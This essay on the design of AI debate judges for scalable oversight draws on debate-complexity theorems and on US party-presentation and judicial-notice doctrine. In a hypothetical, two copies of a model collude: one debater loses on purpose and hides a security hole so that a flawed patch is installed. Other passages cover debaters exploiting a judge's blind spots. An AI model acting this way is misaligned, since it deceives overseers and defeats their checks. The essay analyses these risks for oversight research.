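An open judge, which can also use its memory, can escape this problem only if that memory would differ between the two worlds. The judge in the thread-safety dispute remembers an old warning about the function, but that warning exists in both worlds, which differ in whether a later release fixed the fault. The judge can still use the memory to estimate which world is more likely. If 70% of such warnings still hold when recalled, a judge that rules "unsafe" will be right 70% of the time, whether or not it hears the debate.

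Evidence that the debaters can't fake would settle the matter. In Irving and colleagues' image game, a player chooses which pixel to reveal but can't change its colour. The release notes for the installed version of the library would be similar evidence in Alice and Bob's debate. People may judge better when they have such evidence. In Liu and colleagues' detective-story experiment, participants who said they had relied on physical evidence tended to be more accurate, although few participants gave each kind of reason and some stories were harder than others.

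The judge could also check for itself, for example by running the function in many threads at once. Alternatively, lying could have worse consequences for Alice than telling the truth. If an auditor later tests some of the claims and penalises false ones, Alice may be unwilling to say in the second world what she would say in the first, and then the transcripts differ. Economists who model persuasion study penalties like these.

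Irving and colleagues' central claim is that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. This doesn't remove the problem, because Alice can deny every statement in Bob's refutation. The refutation succeeds only if it leads to something the judge can check.

### How little the judge has to inspect

Real debaters don't have unlimited computing power, and a person's judgement isn't a short algorithm. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes doubly-efficient debate, a protocol that deals with both problems. The protocol treats human judgement as an oracle, which in complexity theory means a source that answers questions without showing how it reached the answers.

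Suppose an analyst could settle a question by a procedure of a thousand steps, some of which involve asking a person a question such as "Does this source support this claim?" One debater, Alice, writes out the entire procedure, including the answers she expects the person to give. The other debater, Bob, then names one step he says is wrong. The judge checks only that step, which takes at most one question to the person. The protocol is doubly efficient because the debaters do roughly as much work as the procedure itself requires, and the person does very little.

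Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the debate query complexity of a question as the smallest number of bits a judge must inspect, across the debate and the input, for the honest debater to be able to force the right verdict. The debate itself can be any length.

Their protocol works the same way as Alice's thousand steps. Any yes-or-no computation on bits can be drawn as a circuit of simple gates, where each gate takes two bits and outputs one. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob names a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs, or accepts her computation. For a circuit with m gates, the judge reads log₂(m) bits for Bob's choice and three more for that gate's two inputs and the output Alice gave. The total, log₂(m) + 3, is 23 bits for a circuit with a million gates and 43 for one with a trillion.

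The judge can't do much better than this. If every one of the n input bits can matter, the judge needs at least log₂(n) queries. A judge that makes ℓ queries, each depending on the previous answers, has fewer than 2^ℓ places it could ever look, and these must include every bit that can matter. Letting the judge choose its queries at random saves at most about three. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also show that the problems a judge can settle with a number of queries proportional to log n are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a limited amount of extra advice for each input length. They give a figure of about 20 queries for an input of a million bits, whatever the difficulty of the problem, but this is the minimum, and the upper bound rises slowly with the size of the circuit.

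These numbers measure how much the judge reads, not how often it can be wrong. Because the judge reads so little, an error on any part of it can decide the debate. Suppose the judge assesses 99.9% of all possible steps correctly. A dishonest Alice needs only one false step, and if she knows the judge's blind spots, she will choose one from the remaining 0.1%. Bob can then lose even if he points out the exact flaw.

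The rules for checking a step must also be public. In the gate protocol, everybody knows the circuit, so an honest Alice can be sure that her computation will pass. If the judge privately applied another standard, Alice might lose with a correct argument and have no way to foresee it. The experiments by Kenton and colleagues didn't quite meet this condition, because they let the judge decide whether a result cited without proof was standard or advanced. The theory therefore doesn't support an open judge that doesn't disclose its reasons, even if all its beliefs are true.

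### When the judge starts with a belief

The judge in these protocols has no opinion about the answer until it checks the final step. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, study a judge that has one from the start. In their model, feature debate, the world is a long list of features, and the question is about some function of them. Both debaters can see the whole list. They take turns revealing one feature each for N rounds, and the judge can verify what they reveal. The judge starts with a prior probability for every possible world and revises these probabilities by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief wins.

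If the answer depends on no more features than there are rounds, the debate reaches the correct answer, because the honest debater can reveal every relevant feature alone. With just one more relevant feature, the result can be as wrong as possible.

Suppose the billing patch is safe if and only if three conditions hold, and all three do. Alice argues that it is safe, Bob argues that it is unsafe, and each may reveal one fact. The judge gives each condition an independent 50% chance of holding, so it starts 12.5% confident that the patch is safe. Alice reveals that one condition holds, which raises this to 25%. Bob reveals something irrelevant, so the judge ends the debate 75% confident that the patch is unsafe, even though it is safe.

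A judge with a different prior would have decided correctly. If it gives each condition a 90% chance, its confidence starts at 72.9% and rises to 81% after Alice's turn, so she wins. If one of the conditions had failed, Bob would have revealed that, and the judge's confidence would have fallen to zero. Any prior above about 71% for each condition makes the judge right in every possible case, even if such conditions really hold only half the time and the prior is badly wrong. The prior works here as a burden of proof on Bob, who can meet it with a single fact. A developer could get the same effect, without needing the judge to hold any particular belief, by instructing it to presume that a condition holds unless Bob shows otherwise.

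The judge with the 50% prior loses because it updates on the facts it is shown but ignores why the debaters chose them. It could have reasoned that Bob would have revealed a failed condition if there were one. That inference is sound in this model because Bob can't miss a flaw, though a real debater can.

A judge can't settle some questions if the debate runs out of rounds. For example, if the answer depends on whether an even or odd number of switches are on, and each is equally likely to be on or off, the judge stays at 50% until it has seen every switch. Kovařík and Carey also describe how a dishonest debater can stall by raising unlikely problems that have equally unlikely fixes. Each problem takes one turn to reveal, and the honest debater has to spend another turn revealing the fix. With enough of these problems, the judge will stop the debate before they are all resolved. To detect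 debates that don't track the truth, Kovařík and Carey suggest checking whether the outcome changes much when the debaters speak in the opposite order.

The model is at its best when each fact is independent evidence about the answer. The judge's belief is then a sum, once it is expressed in log-odds (the logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no"):

$$\text{final log-odds} = \text{prior log-odds} + \text{evidence for} - \text{evidence against}$$

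The prior is one more term in this sum, but neither debater supplied it or can remove it. Suppose the judge starts out 70% confident that the patch is unsafe. Alice reveals a fact that is three times as likely if the patch is safe, and Bob reveals one that is twice as likely if it is unsafe. The judge ends up 61% confident that the patch is unsafe and rules for Bob. If it had started at 50%, it would have ended at 40% and ruled for Alice. The prior should affect the ruling this way if it rests on good, separate evidence. But if the judge leans towards "unsafe" because it once read the warning that Bob now presents, it counts the same warning twice. This would be hard for a language model to avoid, because it usually can't identify where its leanings come from.

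The problem doesn't arise in Kovařík and Carey's model, because the judge's prior is the true distribution from which worlds are drawn and the judge updates it without error. The model therefore shows what a judge could do with perfect background knowledge, but not whether a judge with imperfect background knowledge should use it.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

All these results assume that an honest Bob can find the flaw. In 2020 the researcher Beth Barnes described the obfuscated arguments problem, in which he can't. Alice makes a long argument that contains a mistake, and neither debater can find the mistake in a reasonable amount of time. Bob may be sure that the conclusion is false, but if the argument has a thousand steps and they all look sound, a step he picks at random has only a one in a thousand chance of being the bad one. The judge can't tell him from a dishonest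 Bob attacking a correct argument. This is a practical version of the two worlds with one transcript, except that the texts do differ, in a place nobody can find.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* shows that this problem arises in natural recursive versions of doubly-efficient debate, where each claim is broken into smaller ones as the debate proceeds. Writing out the whole argument in advance avoids the problem but is often impractical. For example, if Alice supports each claim with 99 others, three levels deep, the bottom level has 970,299 claims.

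*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) describes a form of debate in which Bob no longer has to find the mistake in Alice's argument. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims, and Bob, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true. Alice then has to pick one of his estimates and argue that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If she doesn't know where her own argument goes wrong, she has trouble saying which estimate is off. The method works only for stable arguments, meaning those where small errors in the estimates don't change the conclusion.

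*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a later protocol that handles the same class of arguments and is easier to follow. Suppose Alice defends a statistical assumption by saying that most of the literature supports it. She claims that 66 of the 99 papers are sound and support her. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. Bob doesn't need to know which ones, because if he picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a one in four chance of hitting a false one. If Alice instead claims exactly 50 supporting papers, a single false claim is enough to overturn her majority, and a random pick has only a one in 50 chance of finding it. The protocol lets Bob object that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, and she loses at once.

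Li and colleagues measure this sensitivity by a number ρ, the fractional block sensitivity. It is 4 for the argument with 66 papers, and n for an argument that needs all of its n steps to be true. When an argument has d levels, a lying Alice gets caught with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With three levels and ρ = 4, that probability is at least one in 64, so 300 repetitions catch her more than 99% of the time. This takes 300 human judgements instead of 970,299. They also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if its only access to the human judge is through questions and answers.

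The guarantee assumes that each of those judgements is right. If the judge wrongly rejects a true claim 1% of the time, an honest Alice will have at least one claim rejected in 95% of such runs of 300. The developer could tolerate a few rejections, but an honest Alice would have about three on average and a dishonest one perhaps no more than eight, which leaves little room for a threshold that separates them.

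Outside knowledge about the conclusion can help a judge reject an obfuscated argument. Anyone who knows that 1 doesn't equal 2 can reject a thousand-step proof that it does, without finding the error. But a judge that already knows the answer has little need for a debate. Knowledge about individual steps is less useful, because it has to cover the step that is wrong, and Alice can avoid subjects she expects the judge to know well. A judge may also know that long arguments of a certain type often fail, but this is a reason to doubt honest and dishonest arguments alike. It does help to see that an argument would fail if any one of its many steps were wrong. Li and colleagues say one should be very suspicious of such arguments when the steps depend on fuzzy human judgement. The judge can see this weakness in the argument's structure without knowing the subject, and their protocol has Bob point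 it out.

### When the judge is wrong in a regular way

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, replaces the assumption that the judge is always right with a weaker one. The human judge may err on at most a small fraction ε of questions from a specified distribution, and nobody knows which questions these are. Irving's protocol lets Bob, who is attacking Alice's claim, change some of the human answers. If the errors are few enough and Bob can find them, he can correct the ones that would have helped a dishonest Alice. An honest Alice needs an argument that still holds after any changes Bob makes. This requirement, like Li and colleagues' protocol, rules out arguments that depend on getting every detail right.

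In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asked how anybody would decide what ε should be. Testing an AI judge on questions with known answers would give an estimate of ε, but debaters trained against the judge will look for questions unlike those in the test.

Another idea is to use several judges. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes results, beginning with Condorcet's, showing that a majority tends to do better than a single person under suitable conditions. If each judge is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of seven 87%. But if they are all right on the same 70% of questions, a jury of any size is still right only 70% of the time. If Alice can steer the debate to one of the other 30%, every judge will get it wrong.

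Voudouris, Witte and Akata address this problem in a 2026 paper on judge exploitation, which they call judge hacking. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and co-authors predict that majority voting will preserve a bias the judges share, and that adding more of the same judges won't remove it. Carro and colleagues' own panels of identical models behaved that way. Voudouris and co-authors also argue that a jury should be measured by its worst-case accuracy on the claims a debater could bring before it, not by its average accuracy. They leave open how to use the judges' stated confidence, how diverse the judges should be, whether they should deliberate, and whether to mix people with AI systems.

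The worst-case standard makes sense for training, where debaters have many chances to find a weak spot. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that models from different companies still make overlapping errors, so a jury of them probably wouldn't meet this standard without some other check.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) gives a further reason to worry about rare errors. It points out that debate is meant for training models, but most of the theory analyses a single game before a known judge. The paper treats the training itself as a learning problem and finds that a few wrong verdicts can lead to a large error in what the model learns.

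### Which knowledge the proofs call on

The judge in these theorems is only partly confined. It ignores almost everything it knows until the last step, when somebody has to say whether a particular paper supports a particular claim. Li and colleagues leave this to the human oracle, who needs a good deal of background knowledge about statistics and about how people in that field write. The judge also needs language, logic and the agreed rules for what counts as a valid step. So the theory fits a judge that may use whatever it knows on the final question, but only the rules of the debate before that. None of the four designs set out earlier draws the line there, though a developer could easily add it to a judge's instructions.

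Much of the judge's other knowledge is not needed in the proofs. The judge never has to raise its own objection or recall a fact about a step that Bob didn't challenge, because an ideal Bob challenges the right one. It also doesn't need an opinion about the overall answer, except in feature debates that end too early. All this depends on Bob challenging the right step. In the original version of the thread-safety dispute, he let Alice's claim about the function pass. If that was an oversight, no theorem applies, and only the judge's memory of the warning points to the flaw.

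The proofs assume that the judge's knowledge is correct and up to date. The oracle's answers are correct by definition, and even Irving's weaker version requires errors to be rare. For the billing patch, the final question would be whether the function is thread-safe in the installed version, and a language model answering from memory may have learned about a different version. The documentation for the installed version, or a test that runs the function in several threads, is much closer to the kind of check the theorems assume.

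## Party presentation: may the judge raise a point nobody argued?

American law has separate rules for the facts a judge recalls and the arguments a judge thinks of. Rules of evidence and judicial notice cover facts, such as the old warning in the thread-safety dispute. The principle of party presentation covers issues and arguments, such as the objection that the patch will charge some customers twice, so a court can violate it by raising an argument of its own, even if it has learned no new facts.

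Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, gives the example of a man whose intellectual property someone uses without permission, but without causing him economic harm. He might still be entitled to a royalty. If he never asks for one, the court isn't supposed to award it, even if the judge knows the law allows it.

### From Greenlaw to Margolin

The Supreme Court set out the principle of party presentation in *Greenlaw v. United States* (2008), which FindLaw reproduces. Michael Greenlaw, a member of a Minneapolis drug gang, appealed his 442-month sentence as too long. It was actually too short, because his second firearms conviction carried a minimum of 25 years and the trial court had given him 10. The prosecutors mentioned this in defending the sentence, but they didn't appeal. The appeals court added the missing 15 years anyway. The Supreme Court overturned the increase,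 even though it agreed that the trial court had plainly erred. Congress had left it to senior government lawyers to decide whether to seek a longer sentence, and Greenlaw had no warning that his own appeal could add 15 years to his.

Party presentation can therefore protect the parties' choices even when that leads to a legally incorrect result. That reason doesn't apply to AI debate, because the company wants to know whether its patch is safe, and neither Alice nor Bob has a right to leave a flaw unmentioned. So an AI judge should keep quiet about points nobody argued only if that leads to better verdicts or better debaters.

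The next case concerned Evelyn Sineneng-Smith, an immigration consultant who charged clients $6,800 each for applications she knew had missed the deadline. A jury convicted her under a law against encouraging people to stay in the country illegally. On appeal, she argued mainly that the law didn't cover her conduct and that, if it did, it violated her own First Amendment rights. After hearing the case, the appeals judges invited three outside organisations to address other questions, including whether the law was overbroad, meaning it would punish too much protected speech by other people. They gave the organisations 20 minutes of argument and her lawyer 10, and then struck the law down as overbroad. The Supreme Court unanimously called this handling of the appeal an abuse of discretion in *United States v. Sineneng-Smith* (2020). Pohlman (2022) counted 134 cases in which state and federal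 courts cited the decision in its first year.

*Clark v. Sweeney* began with a murder trial in Maryland. The jury had to consider whether Jeremiah Sweeney could have fired the fatal shot from where he was, given the angle of the wound. One juror visited the crime scene on his own and told the others about it. They reported him to the court, and the two sides agreed to dismiss him and continue with eleven jurors, who convicted Sweeney.

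Sweeney later claimed in federal court only that his lawyer had been ineffective in not having the remaining jurors questioned about the visit. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ordered a new trial on a different ground, holding that the juror, the judge and the lawyer had together deprived Sweeney of an impartial jury and of his right to confront the witnesses against him. In *Clark v. Sweeney* (2025), the Supreme Court wrote that courts call balls and strikes but "don't get a turn at bat". It reversed because Sweeney had never made the claim the Fourth Circuit relied on and Maryland had never had a chance to answer it.

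This case shows both ways of going beyond the record. The juror collected his own facts, which no lawyer could test by cross-examination, and the appeals court added an argument based on facts already in the file.

Six months later, the Supreme Court ruled against the same appeals court again in *Margolin v. NAIJ* (2026). An association of immigration judges had challenged a policy requiring its members to get a supervisor's approval for speeches about their official duties. Federal law sends most workplace complaints by federal employees to the Merit Systems Protection Board, not to a district court. The association accepted this and argued only that the law didn't cover its type of complaint.

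In *National Association of Immigration Judges v. Owen* (2025), the Fourth Circuit held that the law covered the complaint but didn't dismiss the case. It pointed out that the president had removed the Special Counsel, who investigates complaints and can take them to the board, and two of the board's members, which left the board without a quorum. The judges wrote that they could not allow "our black robes to insulate us" from the public record. Congress might not have wanted employees to depend on a system that had stopped working as designed, so the court sent the case back for a trial judge to investigate.

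The Supreme Court reversed because it objected to the new issue, though it didn't dispute the removals. The association had argued that the law didn't cover its complaint, and the appeals court had turned this into the much broader argument that the law might no longer cover anyone's complaint. Neither side had had a chance to address the broader argument.

On this reasoning, a judge who is allowed to notice a fact isn't automatically allowed to raise any issue the fact suggests. A developer who lets an AI judge use indisputable outside facts must therefore also decide which arguments it may build on them. For example, the judge might be allowed to use a library's release date to check something Bob said, but not to construct an objection he never made.

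### When a court may speak up

Justice Ginsburg wrote in *Sineneng-Smith* that the party presentation principle is "supple, not ironclad". Federal courts must make sure they have jurisdiction, even if nobody disputes it. In the immigration judges' case, the Fourth Circuit checked whether the association had standing to sue, although the government hadn't raised this on appeal. The issue that led to the reversal was also about jurisdiction, and the Supreme Court didn't explain how the two issues differ. A plausible explanation is that the duty to check jurisdiction exists to stop courts from exceeding their power, whereas the Fourth Circuit was looking for a reason to let a case continue.

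The closest equivalent in debate is a question that can't be answered as posed. If the safety of the patch depends on which version of the library the company runs, and nobody has specified the version, the judge should be able to point this out even if neither debater does.

A court may also correct some obvious errors. Under Rule 52(b) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, it may consider a plain error that affects substantial rights even if nobody raised it. The Supreme Court has used this power to help defendants who appealed, but in Greenlaw's case it refused to let an appeals court use it against him. *Sineneng-Smith* also approves of an earlier decision that let a court correct a party's evident miscalculation of a filing deadline. Correcting that miscalculation is much like the debate judge adding up the times of Bob's three calls.

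Once a party has raised an issue, the court can apply the correct law to it even if the lawyers have misread that law. The court isn't "hidebound" by their precise arguments, as *Sineneng-Smith* puts it. According to the law firm Vorys, Judge Patrick Bumatay suggested more broadly that when a party raises a legal theory, judges may consider anything that falls under it.

This gives a judge more freedom when the issue is described more broadly. If the issue between Alice and Bob is whether the patch is safe, the judge can raise almost any flaw, but if it is whether the time limit is too short, the judge can't mention thread safety. Whoever writes an AI judge's instructions would have to decide in advance how broadly to describe the issue.

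Finally, a court can ask the parties for further briefs. An appendix to *Sineneng-Smith* lists cases in which the Supreme Court had recently done this, or had appointed an outside lawyer to defend a ruling that the winning side no longer defended. The Court also appointed a lawyer in Greenlaw's case. The government agreed with Greenlaw that the appeals court was wrong, so the Court invited Jay Jorgensen to defend the appeals court's ruling.

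### Objections to the rule

Amanda Frost (2009), in *The Limits of Advocacy*, defends judges who raise new legal issues. She points out that the Supreme Court decided landmark cases such as *Erie Railroad Co. v. Tompkins* and *Mapp v. Ohio* on grounds the parties never raised. Federal courts' statements of law bind everyone who comes later, so if the parties overlook a relevant argument, or choose not to make it, the court may get the law wrong for people who had no part in the case. She would still require judges to avoid becoming advocates and to give the parties a chance to argue the new issue.

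Frost's argument applies more strongly to debate used for training than to debate used to answer a single question, because a training verdict affects how the model behaves in later cases, somewhat as a precedent affects later litigants.

In *Party presentation*, a column published soon after *Clark*, Rory Little complains that the Supreme Court turned a sensible presumption into a decisive rule without explaining where it came from. The opinion cites no constitutional or statutory basis for the principle and doesn't mention the courts' traditional power to correct a miscarriage of justice. Little also worries that because lawyers differ in skill and resources, a party can lose because its lawyer missed something. He still thinks the Fourth Circuit should have asked Maryland to respond before ordering a new trial.

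The Supreme Court doesn't always follow the principle. Little describes an example in a second column, *January's criminal law arguments*. In *Trump v. Illinois*, a dispute about deploying the National Guard, the justices asked for briefs on the meaning of "regular forces", which the parties' first briefs hadn't addressed, and then decided the matter on that point. Justice Alito objected, citing *Clark*. Alito had argued in Greenlaw's case that appeals courts should have discretion to correct serious errors and could ask for more briefs if necessary.

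*Margolin* came after Little's columns. It describes the appeals court's mistake as an abuse of discretion, which implies that judges have some discretion to use. Little's fear of a rule without exceptions therefore seems premature. His complaint that nobody has explained the rule is harder to answer, because *Margolin* doesn't offer much more explanation.

Discretion also has drawbacks. Schwartz (2022) observes that appeals courts often raise issues on their own, and do so arbitrarily and with little transparency. Cesare Cavallini proposes giving American judges a more structured power to raise defences that a party has missed, modelled on European systems where judges routinely intervene but within careful limits. One such limit, from the inquisitorial tradition, is the French rule that a judge must invite the parties' comments on any point the judge raises.

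### Do the reasons apply to AI debaters?

Party presentation aims at accurate and legitimate decisions, according to Coale (2024), and assumes that the parties will find and argue the best points available. The full argument for a silent judge has four premises:

1. Each side will find the points that help it.
2. Each side has a reason to raise them.
3. Nobody has tested a point that the judge invents.
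4. A judge who argues is no longer neutral.

Courts rely on the parties' lawyers to find the right points because lawyers almost always know far more about their cases than judges do, according to a line the Supreme Court quoted in *Greenlaw*. The same should be true of debaters more capable than their judge. But in *Sineneng-Smith*, the Court limited this assumption to parties with competent lawyers, and courts are more willing to help people who represent themselves. A debater early in training is closer to a person without a lawyer. Before telling the judge to rely on such a debater, its developer could plant known flaws in solutions and measure how often the debater finds them.

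Even competent debaters can miss the same point, particularly if both are copies of one model. Suppose each of 100 debates depends on one claim about a library, and the model is wrong about 10 of these claims. Alice makes the false claims sincerely, and Bob, who has the same beliefs, doesn't challenge them. A judge who raises no points of its own gives 10 wrong verdicts. If Bob were a different model that was also wrong about 10% of claims, but independently of Alice, he would miss only about one of the 10 false claims.

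Now suppose the judge comes from a different model and is independently wrong about 30% of the claims. It doubts 7 of the 10 false claims, but also 27 of the 90 true ones. If it acts on all these doubts, it gives 30 wrong verdicts (the 3 false claims it accepts and the 27 true ones it rejects), three times as many as if it had ignored them. If it instead raises all 34 doubts with the debaters, and they can settle each one from the library's documentation, only 3 wrong verdicts remain. Raising doubts helps only if the debaters can consult a source like this, because two copies of one model answering from memory will repeat what they already believe.

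The zero-sum reward gives Bob a more direct motive to speak up than most lawyers have, and he gains nothing within a single debate by sparing Alice. Tacit cooperation would require the debaters to want something other than the reward. For example, two copies of a model might both prefer that the company install a patch with a hidden security hole. Bob could attack the time limit, lose convincingly and never mention the hole, all without communicating with Alice. Training discourages this because Bob would score higher by exposing the hole, but that pressure may disappear once training stops.

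A judge that can't raise new points has no defence against this kind of silence. Returning the point to the debaters doesn't help much either, because both will say the code is fine. When both sides agree, the Supreme Court appoints someone else to argue, as it did with Jorgensen. A developer could similarly add a third debater, preferably one trained separately, and reward it for establishing the point that the other two dismissed.

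*Margolin* shows the risk of relying on an untested point. Justice Thomas, joined by Justice Barrett, wrote separately that the Fourth Circuit's theory, which no party had raised, was also wrong, because removing officials doesn't change what a statute means. The government could have made that argument to the appeals court if the judges had asked. Similarly, if an AI judge notices the double-payment problem, Alice may have an answer to it. That is a reason to ask the debaters about the problem rather than leave it out. Frost, Little and Alito all favour giving the parties a chance to respond.

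A judge who has thought of an argument may be reluctant to see it fail, and so may not be neutral. Unlike a court, a developer can use one copy of the judge to raise points and a fresh copy to decide. The fresh copy has taken no position in the debate, but it has the same background knowledge, so it may accept a point for the same bad reason as the first. Using a different model for the verdict would reduce this problem to the extent that the two models' errors differ.

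### Who earns the reward for the judge's rebuttal?

When the verdict is a training reward, whether the judge raises a point nobody argued also affects what the debaters learn. Suppose the winner of the thread-safety dispute gets 1, the loser gets 0, and Bob has missed that the function isn't thread-safe.

If the judge supplies the missing rebuttal and rules for Bob, Alice rightly gets nothing for her false claim. But Bob gets the full reward for a weak objection about the time limit, and training makes him more likely to argue that way again. He also has less reason to learn to find the flaw himself. If the judge never supplied rebuttals, finding it would raise his reward from 0 to 1. If the judge would supply this one 70% of the time, he averages 0.7 without finding the flaw, so finding it gains him only 0.3.

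If the judge stays silent, Bob rightly gets nothing, but Alice earns the full reward for a false claim. Bob may not learn much from losing, either. Reinforcement learning strengthens behavior a model has tried, so Bob has to question the function's thread safety at least occasionally before training can reward him for it. If he shares Alice's false belief, he may never question it.

Letting both debaters respond to the point solves only part of the problem. If the judge asks whether the function is thread-safe in the installed version, Alice and Bob can both respond with evidence. Alice loses if the function is unsafe, but she can win by showing that a newer release has fixed it. When she loses, though, Bob still gets the full reward for a rebuttal that the judge gave him.

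To avoid both problems, the developer also has to split the reward. The judge could reach one verdict before raising its point and another after hearing the debaters' responses. Alice's reward would depend only on the final verdict, while Bob would get 0.75 for winning the first verdict and 0.25 for winning the final one. The table shows each debater's reward when Bob misses the point, assuming the judge remembers the warning and evidence settles the matter correctly whenever the debaters get to respond.

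| What the judge does | Function is unsafe: Alice / Bob | Newer release fixed it: Alice / Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Stays silent | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| Supplies the rebuttal and rules on it | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 |
| Returns the point, one verdict | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| Returns the point, split reward | 0 / 0.25 | 1 / 0 |

With the split reward, Alice gains nothing from a false claim that the judge catches, and Bob gets four times as much reward for finding the flaw himself as for arguing it after the judge raises it. He still has some reason to argue properly in the second stage, which he wouldn't have if the first verdict determined his whole reward.

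The scheme has drawbacks. The two rewards no longer always add up to 1, so proofs about zero-sum debate don't automatically apply to it. The judge also has to give its first verdict as if it hadn't thought of the point, which a language model may not be able to do. And if the judge doesn't know about the flaw either, Alice's false claim still earns the full reward.

The wording of the judge's question also matters. In *Sineneng-Smith*, the defendant's lawyer dropped her own theory and adopted the one the appeals judges had suggested. Justice Ginsburg asked, "How could she do otherwise?" Bob will do the same if the judge says it remembers a warning about the function, whether or not the warning still holds, so the judge would learn nothing from his agreement. If the judge instead asks which version is installed and what its documentation says about threads, it reveals less of what it believes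 and gives both debaters something they can check.

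## Judicial notice: which outside facts may the judge use?

Courts don't make lawyers prove everything. If a case depends on whether a certain date fell on a Sunday, the judge can check a calendar. Judicial notice covers facts like this, and a similar rule would give an AI judge the same limited power. The hard part is deciding which facts qualify.

### Rule 201, clause by clause

Rule 201 governs judicial notice in American federal courts. The U.S. Code's *Rules of Evidence* print it with the notes of the advisory committee that drafted it. Clause (b) lets a court notice a fact only if it is "not subject to reasonable dispute", and the judge's own knowledge of the fact is not enough. The fact must either be generally known in the area the trial court serves or be one the court can accurately and readily determine from a source whose accuracy nobody could reasonably question.

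A court may notice a fact on its own initiative, and must do so if a party asks and supplies the necessary information. It can do this at any stage, including on appeal. Clause (e) entitles a party who asks to be heard on whether the court should notice the fact and how the court should state it. A party who learns only afterwards that the court has noticed a fact can still ask to be heard. The committee thought this was likely, because judges often take judicial notice of a fact without realising it.

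In a civil case, the judge must tell the jury to accept a noticed fact as conclusive, and the other side can't offer the jury evidence against it. In a criminal case, the jury may reject the fact. The version of the rule sent to Congress made noticed facts binding in both, but a House committee thought this went against the spirit of the right to a jury trial.

Judicial notice can end an argument, so the committee reserved it for facts that are hardly open to dispute. The legal scholar Kenneth Davis wanted courts to notice facts whenever it was convenient, provided the parties had a fair chance to respond. A developer writing a rule for an AI judge faces the same choice between a strict test that makes noticed facts final and a looser one that lets the debaters respond.

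Rule 201 applies only to adjudicative facts, which are the facts of the particular case, such as who did what, where, when, how and why. Legislative facts are facts about the world that judges rely on when deciding what the law should be. In 1958, for example, the Supreme Court kept a rule against testifying against one's spouse, partly because it believed that such testimony would destroy almost any marriage. The committee thought this belief was far from indisputable. It still left judges free to use such beliefs because it accepted Davis's argument that judge-made law would stop developing if judges could consider only indisputable facts.

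This distinction doesn't transfer well to AI debate. Alice and Bob are arguing about one company's patch, but other debaters might argue about whether a tax reduces employment. There the thing in dispute is itself a fact about the world, so an AI judge that could freely use its beliefs about the world would have decided the debate before it began. For debate, it makes more sense to ask whether the judge would use a fact to settle something the verdict depends on, or only to understand and weigh what the debaters have said.

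The judge can't do without the second use. The committee quotes Thayer, who observed in 1898 that every step of reasoning assumes something nobody has proved. When a witness to an accident mentions a "car", everyone in court assumes that it was an automobile and not a railway carriage, moved under its own power and probably had four wheels. Davis estimated that every case involves hundreds or thousands of such facts. The committee didn't try to regulate them.

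It can be hard to tell whether a judge is using outside knowledge to supply a missing fact or to interpret a witness's words. In 1932 an Illinois court refused to take judicial notice that 7956 South Chicago Avenue was in Chicago. The same court later accepted that 8900 South Anthony Avenue was in Chicago, because people in a city usually leave out its name when they give a local address. Neither witness had named the city, but the committee treats the first case as a missing fact and the second as ordinary interpretation of the witness's words.

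### Common sense and a hot car

In *Ross v. United States* (2025), Judges Shanker, Howard and Deahl disagreed about where this line falls. Niya Ross left her dog in a parked car in Washington for more than an hour on a September afternoon, with all four windows open three to five inches. A passer-by heard barking and called for help, and firefighters freed the dog. The trial judge took judicial notice of the day's temperature from a National Weather Service printout (the high was 98°F) and convicted Ross of animal cruelty.

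None of the appeals judges objected to using the printout, but it gave only the outdoor temperature. Nobody had measured the temperature inside the car, and the animal control officer testified that Cinnamon looked fine. The government argued that everyone knows a dog would suffer in those conditions. Shanker, writing for the majority, replied that a court may use common sense to draw inferences from evidence but not to replace it. The government assumed that nothing had kept the car cooler, even though the windows were open and video seemed to show the car in the shade. The majority ordered an acquittal.

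Shanker relied on an earlier case about a stolen Dodge Intrepid. The car was ten years old, fairly clean and in working order, but the court didn't let a jury assume it was worth at least $1,000, because nobody had given its mileage or maintenance history.

In his dissent, Deahl objected that fact-finders aren't "tabula rasa bots whose only inputs are the evidence in the trial record". No witness had testified that a dog is an animal, for instance, but the court would surely let a fact-finder rely on common sense for that. He thought the question is always whether the particular fact is obvious enough. He agreed that a fact-finder should abandon an assumption when the evidence contradicts it, but he thought the evidence here supported it. The officer had answered more than fifty calls about dogs in cars and said that a longer stay could have killed Cinnamon. Cinnamon looked fine after about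 35 minutes, but Ross was still about 45 minutes from returning.

Deahl's dog example shows that a judge must be able to fill some gaps with common sense. But Shanker's approach gives an AI judge a more definite task, which is to ask what ordinary circumstance would defeat an assumption and whether the record rules it out. In the thread-safety dispute, that circumstance is a later release that fixed the fault, and the missing version number corresponds to the missing temperature.

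A criminal court also has a rule for who loses when evidence is missing. The prosecution must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, so the gap in the evidence helped Ross. Neither Alice nor Bob has the burden of proof, so telling their judge not to guess the version doesn't determine who should win. The developer would need to add a default, such as requiring whoever calls the patch safe to show that it is.

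### Asking ChatGPT what everyone knows

Deahl tested his view of common knowledge by asking ChatGPT whether it was harmful to leave a dog in a car for an hour and twenty minutes at 98°F with the windows down a few inches. It answered that this was very harmful. Three law clerks repeated the question and got slightly different answers, all beginning with "Yes". He then asked about an earlier case, in which the court had reversed a conviction for leaving a German shepherd outside for about five hours at 25°F. ChatGPT answered that it depended on the dog's health, coat and shelter, among other things. Both answers matched Deahl's own common sense.

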